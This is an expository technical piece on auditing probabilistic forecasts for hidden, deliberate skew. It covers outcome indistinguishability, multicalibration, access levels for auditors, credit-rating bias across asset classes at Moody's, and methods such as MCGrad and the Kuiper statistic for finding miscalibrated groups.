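With queries, an auditor can change one feature of a case and see how the forecast changes. Suppose the data include 10,000 small caps, of which the operator holds 2,000. The model identifies the holdings by company name, and its forecasts are five points too high for them and 1.25 points too low for the other 8,000. The operator also makes sure that its holdings are one in five of the small caps at every forecast value. The errors then cancel at each value, because 0.2 × 5 = 0.8 × 1.25, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated on small caps. An auditor whose family includes small caps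 but not the operator's holdings would find nothing wrong.

With query access, the auditor can request a second forecast with only the company's name removed. Suppose this second forecast is the true probability. Removing the name then lowers the forecast by five points for companies the operator holds and raises it by 1.25 points for the rest. Without a list of the operator's holdings, the auditor can use a distinguisher that returns yes when the forecast falls by at least three points and the asset wins. Its advantage is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

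This distinguisher does not penalize the model merely for using the name. If those 2,000 companies did win five points more often than similar ones, real and simulated outcomes would match and its advantage would be zero. An auditor who objects to using a feature at all needs a different kind of rule.

The extra power comes from choosing queries after seeing the case. Dwork and colleagues consider an auditor who can query the predictor in advance but must reduce the findings to t bits of notes before any cases arrive. A sample-access family can match this auditor by including one distinguisher for each of the 2ᵗ possible sets of notes. This is practical only when the notes are very short. A plain list of which 2,000 of the 10,000 small caps the operator holds takes about 7,200 bits, and no one could check 2⁷²⁰⁰ distinguishers one by one. An auditor who can query the predictor as each case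 arrives needs only one distinguisher.

Access to the code could make the search more direct. An auditor might find a list of company names in the program and check the outcomes of the cases that match it. As with the name test, the predictor fails only if its forecasts for those cases are wrong.

### How large the predictor has to be

A predictor that satisfies OI exists at every level, whatever the true probabilities are. Dwork and colleagues prove this by adapting the multicalibration algorithm to look for a distinguisher whose advantage exceeds ε. If it finds one, it updates the forecasts to

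p(x) + (Δ/2) · (S₁(x) − S₀(x))

and cuts them off at 0 and 1. Here Δ is the chance of a yes on real outcomes minus the chance on simulated ones. Each update reduces the average squared distance to p* by at least Δ² − Δ²/4, which is more than 3ε²/4. The distance is at most 1 at the start, so the algorithm makes at most 4/(3ε²) updates.

The updates are smaller than those of the multicalibration algorithm, which could correct the small-cap forecasts in one step. For a distinguisher that returns yes when a small cap wins, Δ is −0.001, so the first update lowers the small-cap forecasts by 0.05 percentage point. Each later update removes 1% of the remaining skew. With ε = 0.0002, the algorithm needs about 160 updates to shrink the skew from five points to one.

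Every update adds a distinguisher to the predictor, so the predictor's final size depends on what the distinguishers do. The table gives predictor sizes that always suffice, measured in elementary logical operations. The largest distinguisher has size s and makes at most q queries, and each case's record has d bits.

| Level | Sufficient size of the predictor |
|---|---|
| No access or sample access | O(s/ε²) |
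| Query access | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access, with distinguishers whose size can grow as a fixed power of d plus the program's length | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

None of these bounds depends on how complicated the true probabilities are. Query access can make the predictor much larger because the distinguisher queries the current predictor, so the updated predictor has to contain copies of the old one. An update with q queries can produce 2q + 1 copies. The test that removes the company's name takes two queries, one with the name and one without, so ten updates based on it could multiply the predictor's size by 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm might need as many as 133 updates.

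Giving distinguishers access to the predictor's code requires a much larger predictor only if they can analyze that code in depth. If their size grows no faster than roughly the square root of the code's length, a predictor of size O(s/ε⁴) is enough.

### Why query and code access are hard to satisfy

Some of this computation is unavoidable, under an assumption about counting cliques. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all connected to one another. The known methods for counting cliques of k points in a network of n points take time that grows like n raised to a multiple of k. Counting is much easier if we can look up the counts for slightly smaller cliques. For example, a four-point clique containing a point v consists of v and a triangle among v's neighbors, so adding up the triangles among every point's neighbors counts each four-point clique four times.

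Dwork and colleagues construct an artificial world in which each case consists of a network and a clique size j, and the outcome is a bit computed from the number of cliques of that size. For each j, a distinguisher queries the predictor about cliques of size j − 1, uses the answers to compute the correct outcome for size j with little computation, and compares it with the outcome it received. This check works if the predictor is right about size j − 1, so by induction the predictor has to be right for most networks at every size up to the largest, which is the hardest problem in the series.

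Suppose counting cliques of k vertices takes at least n^(αk) time for some constant α > 0. Then, with ε = 1/(100k) and distinguishers that run in about n³ time, no predictor that runs much faster than n^(αk) satisfies OI with query access. The exponent grows in proportion to 1/ε. The same difficulty applies to code access, since distinguishers that have the predictor's code can make the queries themselves. With sample access, the predictor never needs to be larger than the distinguishers by more than a factor of order 1/ε².

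The evidence for the clique assumption has weakened since 2020. Dwork and colleagues cited earlier proofs that much faster clique counting would refute #ETH, the counting version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of ETH with a computer-checked proof. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the algorithm also counts solutions exactly, so it refutes #ETH too. This removes a reason to believe that clique counting is hard, but doesn't show that it is easy. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set among the problems that the refutation speeds up, and finding a clique is the same problem with connected and unconnected pairs swapped. But the speedup is over methods that take exponential time in the size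 of the network, so it helps little when the clique size k is small and fixed.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites a paper titled "The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good". The hypothesis usually known by that name specifies the exact exponent of the best known method. The OI result needs only some exponent proportional to k, so it could still hold if that hypothesis were refuted. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) instead assumes, roughly, that no single exponent works for finding cliques of every size. A version of that assumption would presumably still rule out one fixed exponent for every tolerance in OI, although the exponent might grow more slowly than 1/ε.

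A second hardness result uses no cliques and relies on a milder assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE, meaning that some problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory have no fast randomized algorithm. Under this assumption, no fast predictor can satisfy certain families of fast distinguishers with query access. However, the tolerance has to shrink as the records get longer, and the outcomes in the artificial world take exponential time to compute.

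The two results rule out a method that takes little compute and works for every possible world. A market may be much easier than the hardest of those worlds, so neither result shows that forecasts of asset prices are hard to make indistinguishable.

### The argument for giving auditors query access

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query prediction algorithms such as the risk-assessment programs that many American courts use. With the same amount of computation, an auditor who can send queries can run significantly stronger tests than one who sees only past cases and forecasts. The clique-counting result and the result that assumes BPP ≠ PSPACE both support this conclusion.

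The name-removal test is probably a better argument for a financial regulator. It relies on no unproven assumptions, and the operator can answer the queries without handing over the model's code or weights. But the definition takes for granted that the predictor answering the queries also issues the forecasts. An operator could answer the auditor's queries with an unskewed model and send clients forecasts from a skewed one. This problem belongs with the discussion below of which forecasts an auditor must see.

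### Why passing does not make the forecasts true

Suppose the event is certain for half of all cases and impossible for the other half, and no efficient method can tell from the features which cases are which. A forecast of 1/2 for every case then satisfies OI for all efficient distinguishers, as Dwork and colleagues explain, even though every forecast is off by 50 percentage points. A distinguisher that returns yes for events in the certain half and for non-events in the impossible half would have an advantage of 0.5, but writing it requires knowing p*.

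Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, prediction indistinguishability, which compares forecasts with p* directly. The tester receives a real outcome together with either the true probability or the forecast. One simple distinguisher is enough to reject the forecast of 1/2 in this example. Given outcome y and probability v, it returns "no" with probability |y − v| and "yes" otherwise. The true probabilities here are all 0 or 1, so the distinguisher always returns "yes" when given those, but it returns "yes" only half the time when given the forecasts. Nobody can run this test on real data, however, because it needs the true probabilities.

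Whether a predictor passes also depends on what the record contains. Two stocks with identical records must get the same forecast, however different their prospects, and no distinguisher can separate them. Dwork and colleagues suggest adding features over time, adding distinguishers that use them, and continuing to update the existing predictor. Each useful addition brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities given the fuller record, so only a limited number of additions can improve them much. In the trading example, adding the operator's positions to the record would let even an auditor with sample access isolate the 2,000 companies whose forecasts are too high.

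## Do these tests catch skew confined to one asset class?

A calibration test can catch a skew confined to one asset class if the auditor tests that class, or a group that nearly matches it, with a tolerance small enough for the class's share of the forecasts. Credit ratings show how large such a skew can become and how late a test may find it.

### What an A rating meant in different classes

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the seller of a bond usually pays for the rating. In *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund (2017) asked whether the same grade meant the same risk for different kinds of bonds. They used ratings that Moody's, one of the three large agencies, gave between 1980 and 2010. They compared the classes on how often bonds with the same initial grade defaulted, how well the grades ranked bonds by risk, and how often Moody's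 later raised or lowered the grades.

The table covers bonds rated A, Moody's third-highest grade. Structured finance securities are backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages, and divided into slices (tranches) that absorb losses in a fixed order.

| Class | A ratings | Default frequency | Gap from the frequency for all classes, in percentage points | Downgrades minus upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
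| Corporates | 13,635 | 0.51% | −12.2 | +12.4% |
| Municipals | 715 | 0% | −12.7 | −48.1% |
| Sovereigns | 1,965 | 0% | −12.7 | −17.7% |
| Financials | 12,750 | 4.13% | −8.6 | −2.3% |
| Structured finance | 21,682 | 26.97% | +14.3 | +36.4% |
| All | 50,747 | 12.7% | 0 | |

The default frequencies and rating changes come from a summary by the Review of Finance, which published the study. The counts come from a 2013 version of the study, whose tables appear in the Consumer Federation of America's letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Request for Re-Proposal Relating to Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014).

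An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would see that about one in eight A ratings ended in default, but not that the rate was more than twice as high for structured finance and much lower for the other four classes.

The zero for municipal bonds is uncertain because the study had only a sample of them. If A-rated municipals had the same default probability as corporates, 715 independent bonds would have no defaults about 2.6% of the time. The figures for the safer classes also changed between drafts. Kimes (2011), in *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias*, cited an early version with frequencies of 0.49% for municipals and 1.83% for corporates. The structured finance figure hardly changed from the 27.2% in that version.

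### Did leniency follow the money?

Cornaggia and colleagues found that Moody's was most lenient with the asset classes that brought in the most revenue. According to the Review of Finance, structured finance ratings earned 2.5 times as much as corporate bond ratings in 2005, but less than corporate bond ratings by 2009. *Securitization Rating Performance and Agency Incentives* (Rösch and Scheule, 2011) puts Moody's 2007 fees at $873 million for structured finance, $412 million for corporates, $274 million for financial institutions, and $221 million for public projects and infrastructure.

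Financials do not fit the pattern well. Moody's earned less from them than from corporates, yet their A-rated bonds defaulted eight times as often. One exception matters when there are only five classes. A banking crisis would also raise defaults among financials, regardless of what Moody's earned from them.

Cornaggia and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first is that agencies disagree about bonds that are hard to assess, and the seller picks the highest rating. But municipal and sovereign bonds are also hard to assess, because their issuers follow varying accounting standards, and Moody's rated those most strictly. Kimes reports that the researchers also argued that, if this explanation were right, simple pools of credit card debt would have been rated less generously than companies with complicated finances, and they were not. The second explanation is that regulated investors,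 such as insurers, press agencies for high grades so that they may hold more bonds. That pressure would inflate ratings in every class at all times, but the inflation was specific to certain classes and periods.

These replies weaken the alternative explanations but don't prove the motive. The published abstract of *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes* gives two causes: differences in the agency's incentives and in the underlying risks.

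### Grades are not probabilities

Testing calibration in the strict sense requires a stated probability for each rating. Moody's did not say what default probability an A rating stood for, so an auditor of its ratings can only compare asset classes with each other. In a 2012 report to Congress, the SEC's staff found that one agency outside the official register did tie its grades to specified default probabilities.

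Comparing each asset class's default rate with the overall rate can mislead when one class dominates. In the study, structured finance received 93% of all Aaa ratings (the top grade). Its Aaa securities defaulted 3.64% of the time, compared with 3.39% for all Aaa ratings. Measured against the overall rate, structured finance would look almost perfectly calibrated, while sovereigns, which never defaulted at that grade, would look 3.4 percentage points too harshly rated. If Moody's had stated a default probability near the corporate rate of 0.16%, the same data would show structured finance defaulting about 3.5 points more often than forecast.

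The comparison is still a fair check on what Moody's told investors. One of its managing directors wrote to the SEC that people use its ratings to compare risk across industries and asset classes. Municipal bonds were a partial exception. Kimes explains that Moody's rated them on a separate scale for decades and argued that sophisticated investors knew this. In 2010 Moody's moved municipal ratings closer to the corporate scale, which may explain some of the municipal upgrades in the table.

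The separate scale raised borrowing costs for municipalities. The Consumer Federation of America cites research finding that dropping it raised the ratings of more than $642 billion of municipal debt and lowered that debt's average yield by 0.19 percentage point. That comes to savings of about $1.2 billion a year.

The Federation wanted the SEC to make agencies state an acceptable range of default probabilities for every grade and asset class, and to make them correct their methods if a gap lasted more than a year or two. This would amount to a calibration test on each class. The SEC's staff had recommended no further action on standardizing ratings, partly because comparability might not be feasible. Cornaggia and colleagues also expected that rules requiring comparable performance would be hard to enforce.

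A trading model that issues probabilities avoids this difficulty, since its forecasts already have a numerical meaning.

### Defaults that come all at once

Moody's objected that the study relied too heavily on the financial crisis. The objection has some merit, because the 21,682 securities were all exposed to the same housing market, so their outcomes were not independent.

Suppose, for simplicity, that A-rated structured securities default 27% of the time in a housing collapse and never otherwise. If the chance of a collapse during the period was 1.9%, their true default probability would match the corporate frequency of 0.51%. If the chance was 20%, their true default probability would be 5.4%, and the ratings would have been far too generous. A single collapse is about ten times as likely under the second assumption as under the first, so it is evidence against the ratings, but much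 weaker evidence than thousands of independent defaults would provide.

Two of the study's results do not depend entirely on the crisis. Rating changes differed most across asset classes between 2007 and 2010, but they also differed at other times. The differences also remained after the researchers controlled for each bond's issue date, size, coupon and maturity. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a collapse in house prices hurts mortgage securities much more than other bonds issued in the same year.

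Clustering is also only partly bad luck for the forecaster. Many tranches lose money only when many loans fail together, so the chance of joint failure is a large part of what their ratings should measure. Rösch and Scheule found that ratings did not account enough for this shared risk. The outcomes are therefore noisy but relevant evidence of how generous the ratings were.

In 2006, structured finance would probably have passed a calibration test run on each asset class. According to S&P Global, default rates for structured securities peaked in 2009 and had returned to about their pre-crisis levels by 2020. The class would have clearly failed a test based on defaults only around 2008 or 2009, after investors had bought the securities. The harsh ratings of municipal bonds could have come to light sooner. When Connecticut's attorney general sued the rating agencies in 2008, the suit cited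 internal studies suggesting that the agencies already knew how rarely those bonds defaulted.

Downgrades arrive earlier than defaults but are a less reliable test, because the agency decides when to downgrade. According to the Consumer Federation of America, a 2013 Justice Department complaint alleged that executives at Standard & Poor's, another of the three agencies, stopped a colleague from downgrading subprime mortgage securities because they feared losing business. An auditor should therefore use outcomes that the forecaster does not control. For a model that forecasts next week's prices, these outcomes arrive within a week, although they too will be clustered if assets move together.

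### How close the tested group has to be

Asset classes happened to be good groups for testing Moody's, because its revenue differed so much between them. The skewed set will often match no standard class exactly. Write S for the set with skewed forecasts, T for the closest group that the auditor tests, and μ for mass. With S(x) and T(x) equal to 1 for members and 0 for other cases, the bias on S splits into two parts:

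E[S · (p − p*)] = E[T · (p − p*)] + E[(S − T) · (p − p*)]

Passing the test means that the first part is at most ε. In the second, S − T is zero except for cases that belong to one set and not the other. No forecast can be off by more than 1, so the second part is at most the mass of those mismatched cases. Dividing by the mass of S gives

average skew on S ≤ (ε + μ(S differs from T)) / μ(S)

For multicalibration, the same limit applies to the calibration error within S, because the argument also works when the errors at each forecast value are summed in absolute value.

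In the trading model, S is the operator's 2,000 small caps, with mass 0.02. The last column of the table assumes that no forecast is more than 10 percentage points off, which divides the effect of a mismatch by ten.

| Group that the auditor tests | Tolerance ε | Mismatched mass | Largest skew that can pass | If no forecast is more than 10 points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's 2,000 small caps | 0.001 | 0 | 5 points | 5 points |
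| The operator's 2,000 small caps | 0.0005 | 0 | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| An old list with 1,600 of them and 400 stocks since sold | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 42.5 points | 6.5 points |
| All small caps, if there are 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.08 | No limit | No limit |

With an exact match, the smaller tolerance catches the five-point skew. With the old list, it no longer guarantees a catch.

An operator could exploit the old list by using stocks it has sold to offset the skew. The five-point skew on the 1,600 listed stocks gives a bias of 0.016 × 0.05 = 0.0008, which would fail the test. The operator has no stake in the 400 stocks it has sold, so it can set their forecasts 7.5 points too low. This subtracts 0.004 × 0.075 = 0.0003 and brings the total down to 0.0005, which passes. If the forecasts for the sold stocks take the same values as those for the holdings, they also pass multicalibration on the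 list.

An operator who doesn't know which groups the auditor will test cannot plan such an offset, so the loosely matching group works better than the bound suggests. If the other 8,000 small caps have accurate forecasts, the bias on all 10,000 is the same as on the holdings alone. But the larger group adds random variation. With 100,000 cases and probabilities near one half, the standard error of this bias is about 0.0002 for the holdings and 0.0005 for all small caps. The same skew is therefore more than four standard errors when the auditor tests the holdings, but only two when the auditor tests all small caps.

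### Groups built from the forecaster's interest

An auditor can often choose groups that match the skew more closely by considering what the forecaster stands to gain. For a trading firm, the groups could be "assets the operator owns" and "assets the operator has sold short", which earn it a profit if their prices fall. For a rating agency, they could be "securities from the ten clients who pay the most". The auditor then does not have to guess which sector or size of company a dishonest forecaster would target.

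Revenue can also vary within an asset class. The Consumer Federation of America cites a study by He, Qian and Strahan that found that agencies significantly inflated the ratings of their largest clients. A test on structured finance as a whole would average the ratings of large and small clients and understate the inflation for large ones.

Owned and shorted assets need separate groups. An operator who owns 1,000 small caps and has shorted another 1,000 would want forecasts that are too high for the owned stocks and too low for the shorted ones. If both skews are five points, they cancel in a group containing all 2,000 positions. If the owned and shorted stocks are in separate groups, each group has a bias of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, half that of the original example, so the tolerance has to be even smaller.

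The auditor should define the group by the positions the operator held when it issued the forecasts. Traders may sell losing stocks and keep winning ones, so a group based on later positions would contain too many winners and could make honest forecasts look too low. The auditor should also consider orders the operator had already planned, since an operator about to buy a stock may want a forecast that keeps its price down.

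Like the name-removal test, a test on owned stocks does not penalize correct forecasts. If the operator picks stocks well enough that 60% of them win, a forecast of 0.60 for them passes, even if only 55% of otherwise similar stocks win.

If an auditor cannot see the operator's positions, the guarantee does not cover them, and the auditor has to rely on substitutes such as company size, sector or an old list of holdings. The bound above shows how quickly a substitute becomes less useful as its mismatch with the actual positions grows. A regulator may be able to demand the positions, but a client who buys forecasts usually cannot.

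The complaint against Standard & Poor's alleges that the agency had two versions of a model for rating certain pooled debt securities. It allegedly instructed analysts to use the main version for deals that passed it and a more lenient one, called "E3 Low", for deals that failed. If this is true, the natural group to test is the deals rated with E3 Low. No outsider could have identified that group, because only the agency's records would show which deals belonged to it. The deals would also be spread across the published categories.

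An auditor without those records could have a program search for groups with large errors, which is the subject of the next section.

### Opposite skews inside one class

A forecaster can also favor some assets within a class at the expense of others. Multicalibration on small caps caught the exaggerated forecasts because their errors fell at different forecast values and so could not cancel. It misses opposite skews that give different assets the same forecast, because those errors cancel when averaged.

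| Small caps | True probability | Forecast | Skew, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that the operator owns | 0.50 | 0.55 | +5 |
| 1,000 that the operator has shorted | 0.60 | 0.55 | −5 |
| All 2,000 | 0.55 on average | 0.55 | 0 |

These forecasts are perfectly calibrated on small caps, so the family has to include a group that separates the owned stocks from the shorted ones.

Rösch and Scheule describe an incentive for rating agencies to produce something similar. In 2007, Moody's earned 77% of its fees from first ratings and 23% from monitoring existing ones. In their data, 37% of structured finance ratings were from the year the security was created and 63% were from later years. A first rating therefore earned about 5.7 times as much as a year of monitoring. Agencies publish performance figures that average over both, so an agency could attract business with lenient first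 ratings and protect its average with strict later ones. If first ratings understated the default probability by one percentage point, later ratings would need to overstate it by only about 0.6 point (0.37/0.63) to balance them.

Rösch and Scheule found that ratings understated risk in the year a security was created and in years when agencies rated many new securities, so there is reason to test periods as well as classes. They say they are not arguing that fees caused the inaccuracy. Whatever the cause, an auditor could look for skew confined to first ratings by testing them separately from later ratings within each class.

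### Overlapping classes

Many assets belong to several classes, and accurate forecasts in each class do not guarantee accurate forecasts where the classes overlap. Suppose the operator's stake is in small energy companies, and the model skews its forecasts as follows.

| | Energy | Other sectors | Average skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small caps | 1,000 stocks, +5 points | 1,000 stocks, −5 points | 0 |
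| Larger companies | 1,000 stocks, −5 points | 97,000 stocks, +0.05 point | 0 |
| Average skew | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average skew is zero for small caps, larger companies, energy, other sectors and the whole market. If the model also balances the errors at every forecast value, it satisfies multicalibration on all five groups, even though its forecasts for small-cap energy stocks are five points too high. To catch this, the auditor has to test small-cap energy stocks as a separate group.

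Testing some classes also limits the bias on certain combinations of them. If an auditor tests small caps and small-cap energy stocks, each with tolerance ε, the bias on the remaining small caps is the difference between the two biases, so it is at most 2ε. Similarly, the bias on the union of two tested classes that do not overlap is the sum of their biases, so it is also at most 2ε. But as the table shows, the auditor cannot calculate the bias on an untested overlap this way.

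The number of overlaps grows quickly. Eleven sectors, three company sizes and three kinds of position (owned, shorted or none) give 11 × 3 × 3 = 99 combinations, with an average mass of about 1%. At that mass, a tolerance of 0.0005 again allows a skew of five points. The positions are still worth including, because without them a skew on the operator's own holdings can cancel out within each of the 33 combinations of sector and size.

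## Can a skewed subset be found if nobody has named it?

A program can often find a skewed subset that nobody has named if a fairly simple rule over the recorded features picks it out. But for some ordinary families of rules, every fast method must sometimes fail, unless widely held assumptions about computing are wrong.

### Search as a learning problem

Suppose an auditor has 50 yes-or-no facts about each stock, such as whether it is an energy company and whether it fell last month. A computer can check every group defined by up to four of these facts, because there are only about 3.8 million. If a rule can use any number of facts, it can require each one to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. That gives 3⁵⁰ groups, or about 7 × 10²³, which is too many to check one at a time.

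The auditor can instead train a learning algorithm to predict the forecast errors. If z = p(x) − y is the error in each case, the bias on a group g is E[g(x) · z], so a group has a large bias exactly when its membership rule correlates with the errors. To test calibration and not just averages, the auditor repeats the search for each forecast value v, setting z to zero wherever the forecast is not v.

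Weak agnostic learning is the general form of this task. The learner receives cases with labels between −1 and 1. If some rule in the family has a correlation of at least ρ with the labels, the learner must return a rule with a correlation of at least τ, a smaller positive number. "Agnostic" means that nobody assumes any rule in the family predicts the labels well, and "weak" means that the learner only has to do slightly better than chance. In the trading model, the small-cap rule's correlation with the errors is only 0.001.

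Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a fast weak agnostic learner for a family of groups can be used to build a multicalibrated predictor for that family quickly. The learner may return a rule outside the family, but the rule still correlates with the forecast errors, so shifting the forecasts slightly against it brings them closer to the true probabilities. As in the update algorithm described earlier, this process repeats until the learner finds no more such rules.

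The converse also holds, so multicalibration cannot be much easier than weak agnostic learning. Given any weak agnostic learning problem, one can treat its labels as outcomes and build a predictor that is multicalibrated on the family. If some rule in the family picks out cases with unusually many positive labels, the forecasts for those cases must also be unusually high. The forecasts then correlate with the labels, which solves the learning problem.

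### Which families are hard to search

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, prove a similar equivalence for audits of yes-or-no decisions, in which the auditor looks for a group with an unusual approval rate or false positive rate. Under standard assumptions, no fast auditing method works on every data set for two simple families of groups. Groups in the first family are defined by combining any number of yes-or-no features. Groups in the second are defined by a cutoff on a weighted sum of features, such as "size plus twice last month's return is below 3".

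A sharp cutoff can by itself make a skewed subset hard to find. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) studies forecasts that divide probability among k possible outcomes, such as which of 500 stocks will rise most. An auditor might choose a set of stocks, take the cases where their forecast probabilities add up to more than 0.6, and check whether the winner comes from that set as often as forecast. No method can search all such sets and cutoffs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of k) if certain random logic puzzles are as hard as they seem.

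The search is easier if the auditor replaces the cutoff with weights that change gradually as the total rises. It then takes time k^O(1/α) for tolerance α, which is polynomial for any fixed tolerance, but the exponent is on the order of 1,000 at a tolerance of 0.001.

These are worst-case results, and learning algorithms regularly succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues point out that if a standard method such as logistic regression or boosting solves the learning problem on a data set, it also solves the audit there. They used simple regressions to search a data set on crime in American communities for groups treated unfairly, with groups defined by cutoffs on 18 attributes. The search worked well enough to train fairer classifiers.

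If a search finds a group that looks skewed, the auditor can check that group on fresh data. Finding no such group is weaker evidence, because the method may have missed one. Worst-case results also matter more when someone chooses the skew, because an operator who knows the auditor's method can put errors where search is hardest, while accidental errors have no particular tendency to fall there.

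### Searching features instead of listed groups

MCGrad, a method from Meta, searches for miscalibrated groups without being given a list of them. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *MCGRAD* that many of the company's engineers struggled to say which groups mattered. With MCGrad, the engineers name features, such as age and country, and the program looks for groups defined by those features where the forecasts are miscalibrated.

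MCGrad searches for skewed subsets using boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, and boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors.

1. Split the cases into a training set and a validation set.
2. Fit boosted trees to the training outcomes, starting from the current forecasts and also using those forecasts as a feature.
3. Multiply the log-odds of the new forecasts, ln(p/(1 − p)), by whatever constant best fits the training outcomes. It is usually close to 1.
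4. Compute the log loss on the validation set, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If the loss fell, return to step 2 with the new forecasts. If not, discard the last round.
5. Refit the chosen number of rounds on all the cases.

Because the current forecast is one of the features, a tree can isolate "small caps with forecasts between 0.58 and 0.62", which is the kind of set that multicalibration checks. The method needs several rounds because each correction changes the forecasts, which moves cases into different sets. On four of the large public data sets that Tax and colleagues tried, the best number of rounds was between 20 and 35.

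The safeguards against fitting noise also limit what the search can find. By default, every final branch of a tree must contain at least 160 training cases, so a branch cannot isolate a skew on 50 stocks. The validation step can also reject good repairs. Suppose the validation set contains 400 of the operator's 2,000 small caps. Lowering their forecasts from 0.60 to 0.55 would reduce their total log loss by about 2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. Roughly one time in six, a round that made only this repair would raise the validation loss, and MCGrad would discard it.

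An operator could also exploit the fact that trees grow one split at a time. In the earlier example of overlapping classes, forecasts were five points too high for small energy companies, but the errors averaged zero across all small caps and across all energy stocks. Splitting the cases by size or sector alone would not improve the fit, so a tree might never make the first split, even though two splits together would expose the skew. An auditor who suspects this can add combined features, such as "small-cap energy stock", but that amounts to naming the group.

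### Results at Meta

Tax and colleagues first compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, which adjusts all forecasts with the same S-shaped curve and ignores the other features. They ran live A/B tests on 27 models already using Platt scaling. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them, and the platform switched those 24 to MCGrad.

They also applied MCGrad to models on a second platform, in two periods.

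| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 120 | 65 |
| Share with better log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Share with better ECE | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.39% | −0.86% |
| Change in log loss that a tenth of models exceeded | +0.02% | +1.75% |
| Change in ECE that a tenth of models exceeded | +7.56% | +26.23% |

The researchers examined a sample of the worst results and mostly found mistakes by the people who had set up the models, such as training and test data that came from different populations. A market forecaster may face the same problem without making any mistake, because the population itself changes. Tax and colleagues acknowledge that MCGrad can make forecasts worse after such a change.

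These results are impressive for a method run on its default settings, but they measure the overall quality of the forecasts, not calibration within groups. Correcting the operator's skewed small-cap forecasts would improve the trading model's log loss by only about 0.015%, far less than the typical gain at Meta. The engineers who built Meta's models also wanted accurate forecasts and had no reason to hide errors from the search, so the results are weak evidence of how MCGrad would perform against an operator who chose the skew, the features or both.

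### Is ordinary training enough?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues questioned in 2024 whether forecasters need a separate multicalibration step. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) summarizes their finding that, on some benchmark tasks, ordinary methods gave better calibration within groups than setting data aside for a multicalibration algorithm. One such method is isotonic regression, which adjusts all forecasts along a single curve that never decreases. Ordinary methods did better partly because data set aside for multicalibration cannot help train the original model.

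A large neural network that minimizes its loss perfectly is provably multicalibrated on groups that smaller networks can identify, but the theorem does not specify how much smaller those networks must be.

Tax and colleagues dispute the practical conclusion. They started from logistic regression on 11 public data sets and measured how much each method reduced the worst miscalibration in any group.

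| Method | Average reduction on groups generated from the features | Average reduction on groups listed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Boosted trees that receive the listed groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

Isotonic regression did worst on the listed groups, and on three data sets it increased the error on the generated groups. But logistic regression is a simple model that leaves a lot of error to correct, so the comparison doesn't show how much a well-trained complex model would gain. The A/B tests are better evidence of that, since those 27 models already used boosted trees.

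The results may disagree partly because the two studies measured error differently. Hansen and colleagues used the worst error in any group without adjusting for the group's size, and small groups often determined the result. Tax and colleagues divided each group's error by the amount expected from chance.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon provide a more general theory for methods like MCGrad. It relies on the fact that correcting a skew lowers the average squared error, by 0.00005 for the operator's small caps. If boosting continues until no available update lowers the error by that much, no skew of that size can remain on a group of that mass. The squared error starts at about 0.25, so boosting takes at most about 5,000 rounds.

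Earlier theory for this method covered only the average over groups, while their guarantee covers the worst group in the family. But it assumes that every round finds nearly the best update available, which no fast method is guaranteed to do for families that are hard to search.

Whether ordinary training suffices matters less when the forecaster is self-interested. Ordinary training can produce good calibration within groups because it aims at accuracy, but it offers no protection when the operator skews the forecasts after training or trains on trading profit.

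### Measuring miscalibration without bins

An auditor who has found a suspicious group still has to measure how badly calibrated its forecasts are. ECE depends on the choice of bins, so in *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) use the Kuiper statistic instead. They sort the group's cases by forecast, keep a running total of outcome minus forecast, and divide it by the number of cases. The statistic D is the highest value of this running total minus the lowest, including the starting value of zero.

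| Forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast | Running total divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.02 |
| 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.12 |

Here D = 0.16 − (−0.12) = 0.28. This is also the largest total error over any unbroken range of forecasts, in this case from 0.3 to 0.8.

To judge whether 0.28 is a lot, Guy and colleagues divide D by σ, the standard deviation that the final running total would have if the forecasts were correct. For n equally weighted cases with forecasts p,

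σ = √(Σ p(1 − p)) / n

In the example, σ = √0.98 / 5 = 0.198, so D/σ is 1.4. Perfectly calibrated forecasts give an average of up to about 1.6, so these five cases are not evidence of miscalibration.

The operator's 2,000 small caps have D = 0.05 if 1,100 of them win. This is much smaller than 0.28, but σ is only 0.011, so D/σ is about 4.6. Without dividing by σ, a search for the worst group would mostly return tiny groups, because their D can be large by chance. Ten perfectly calibrated stocks with forecasts of 0.50 would typically have a D of about 0.2, four times that of the small caps.

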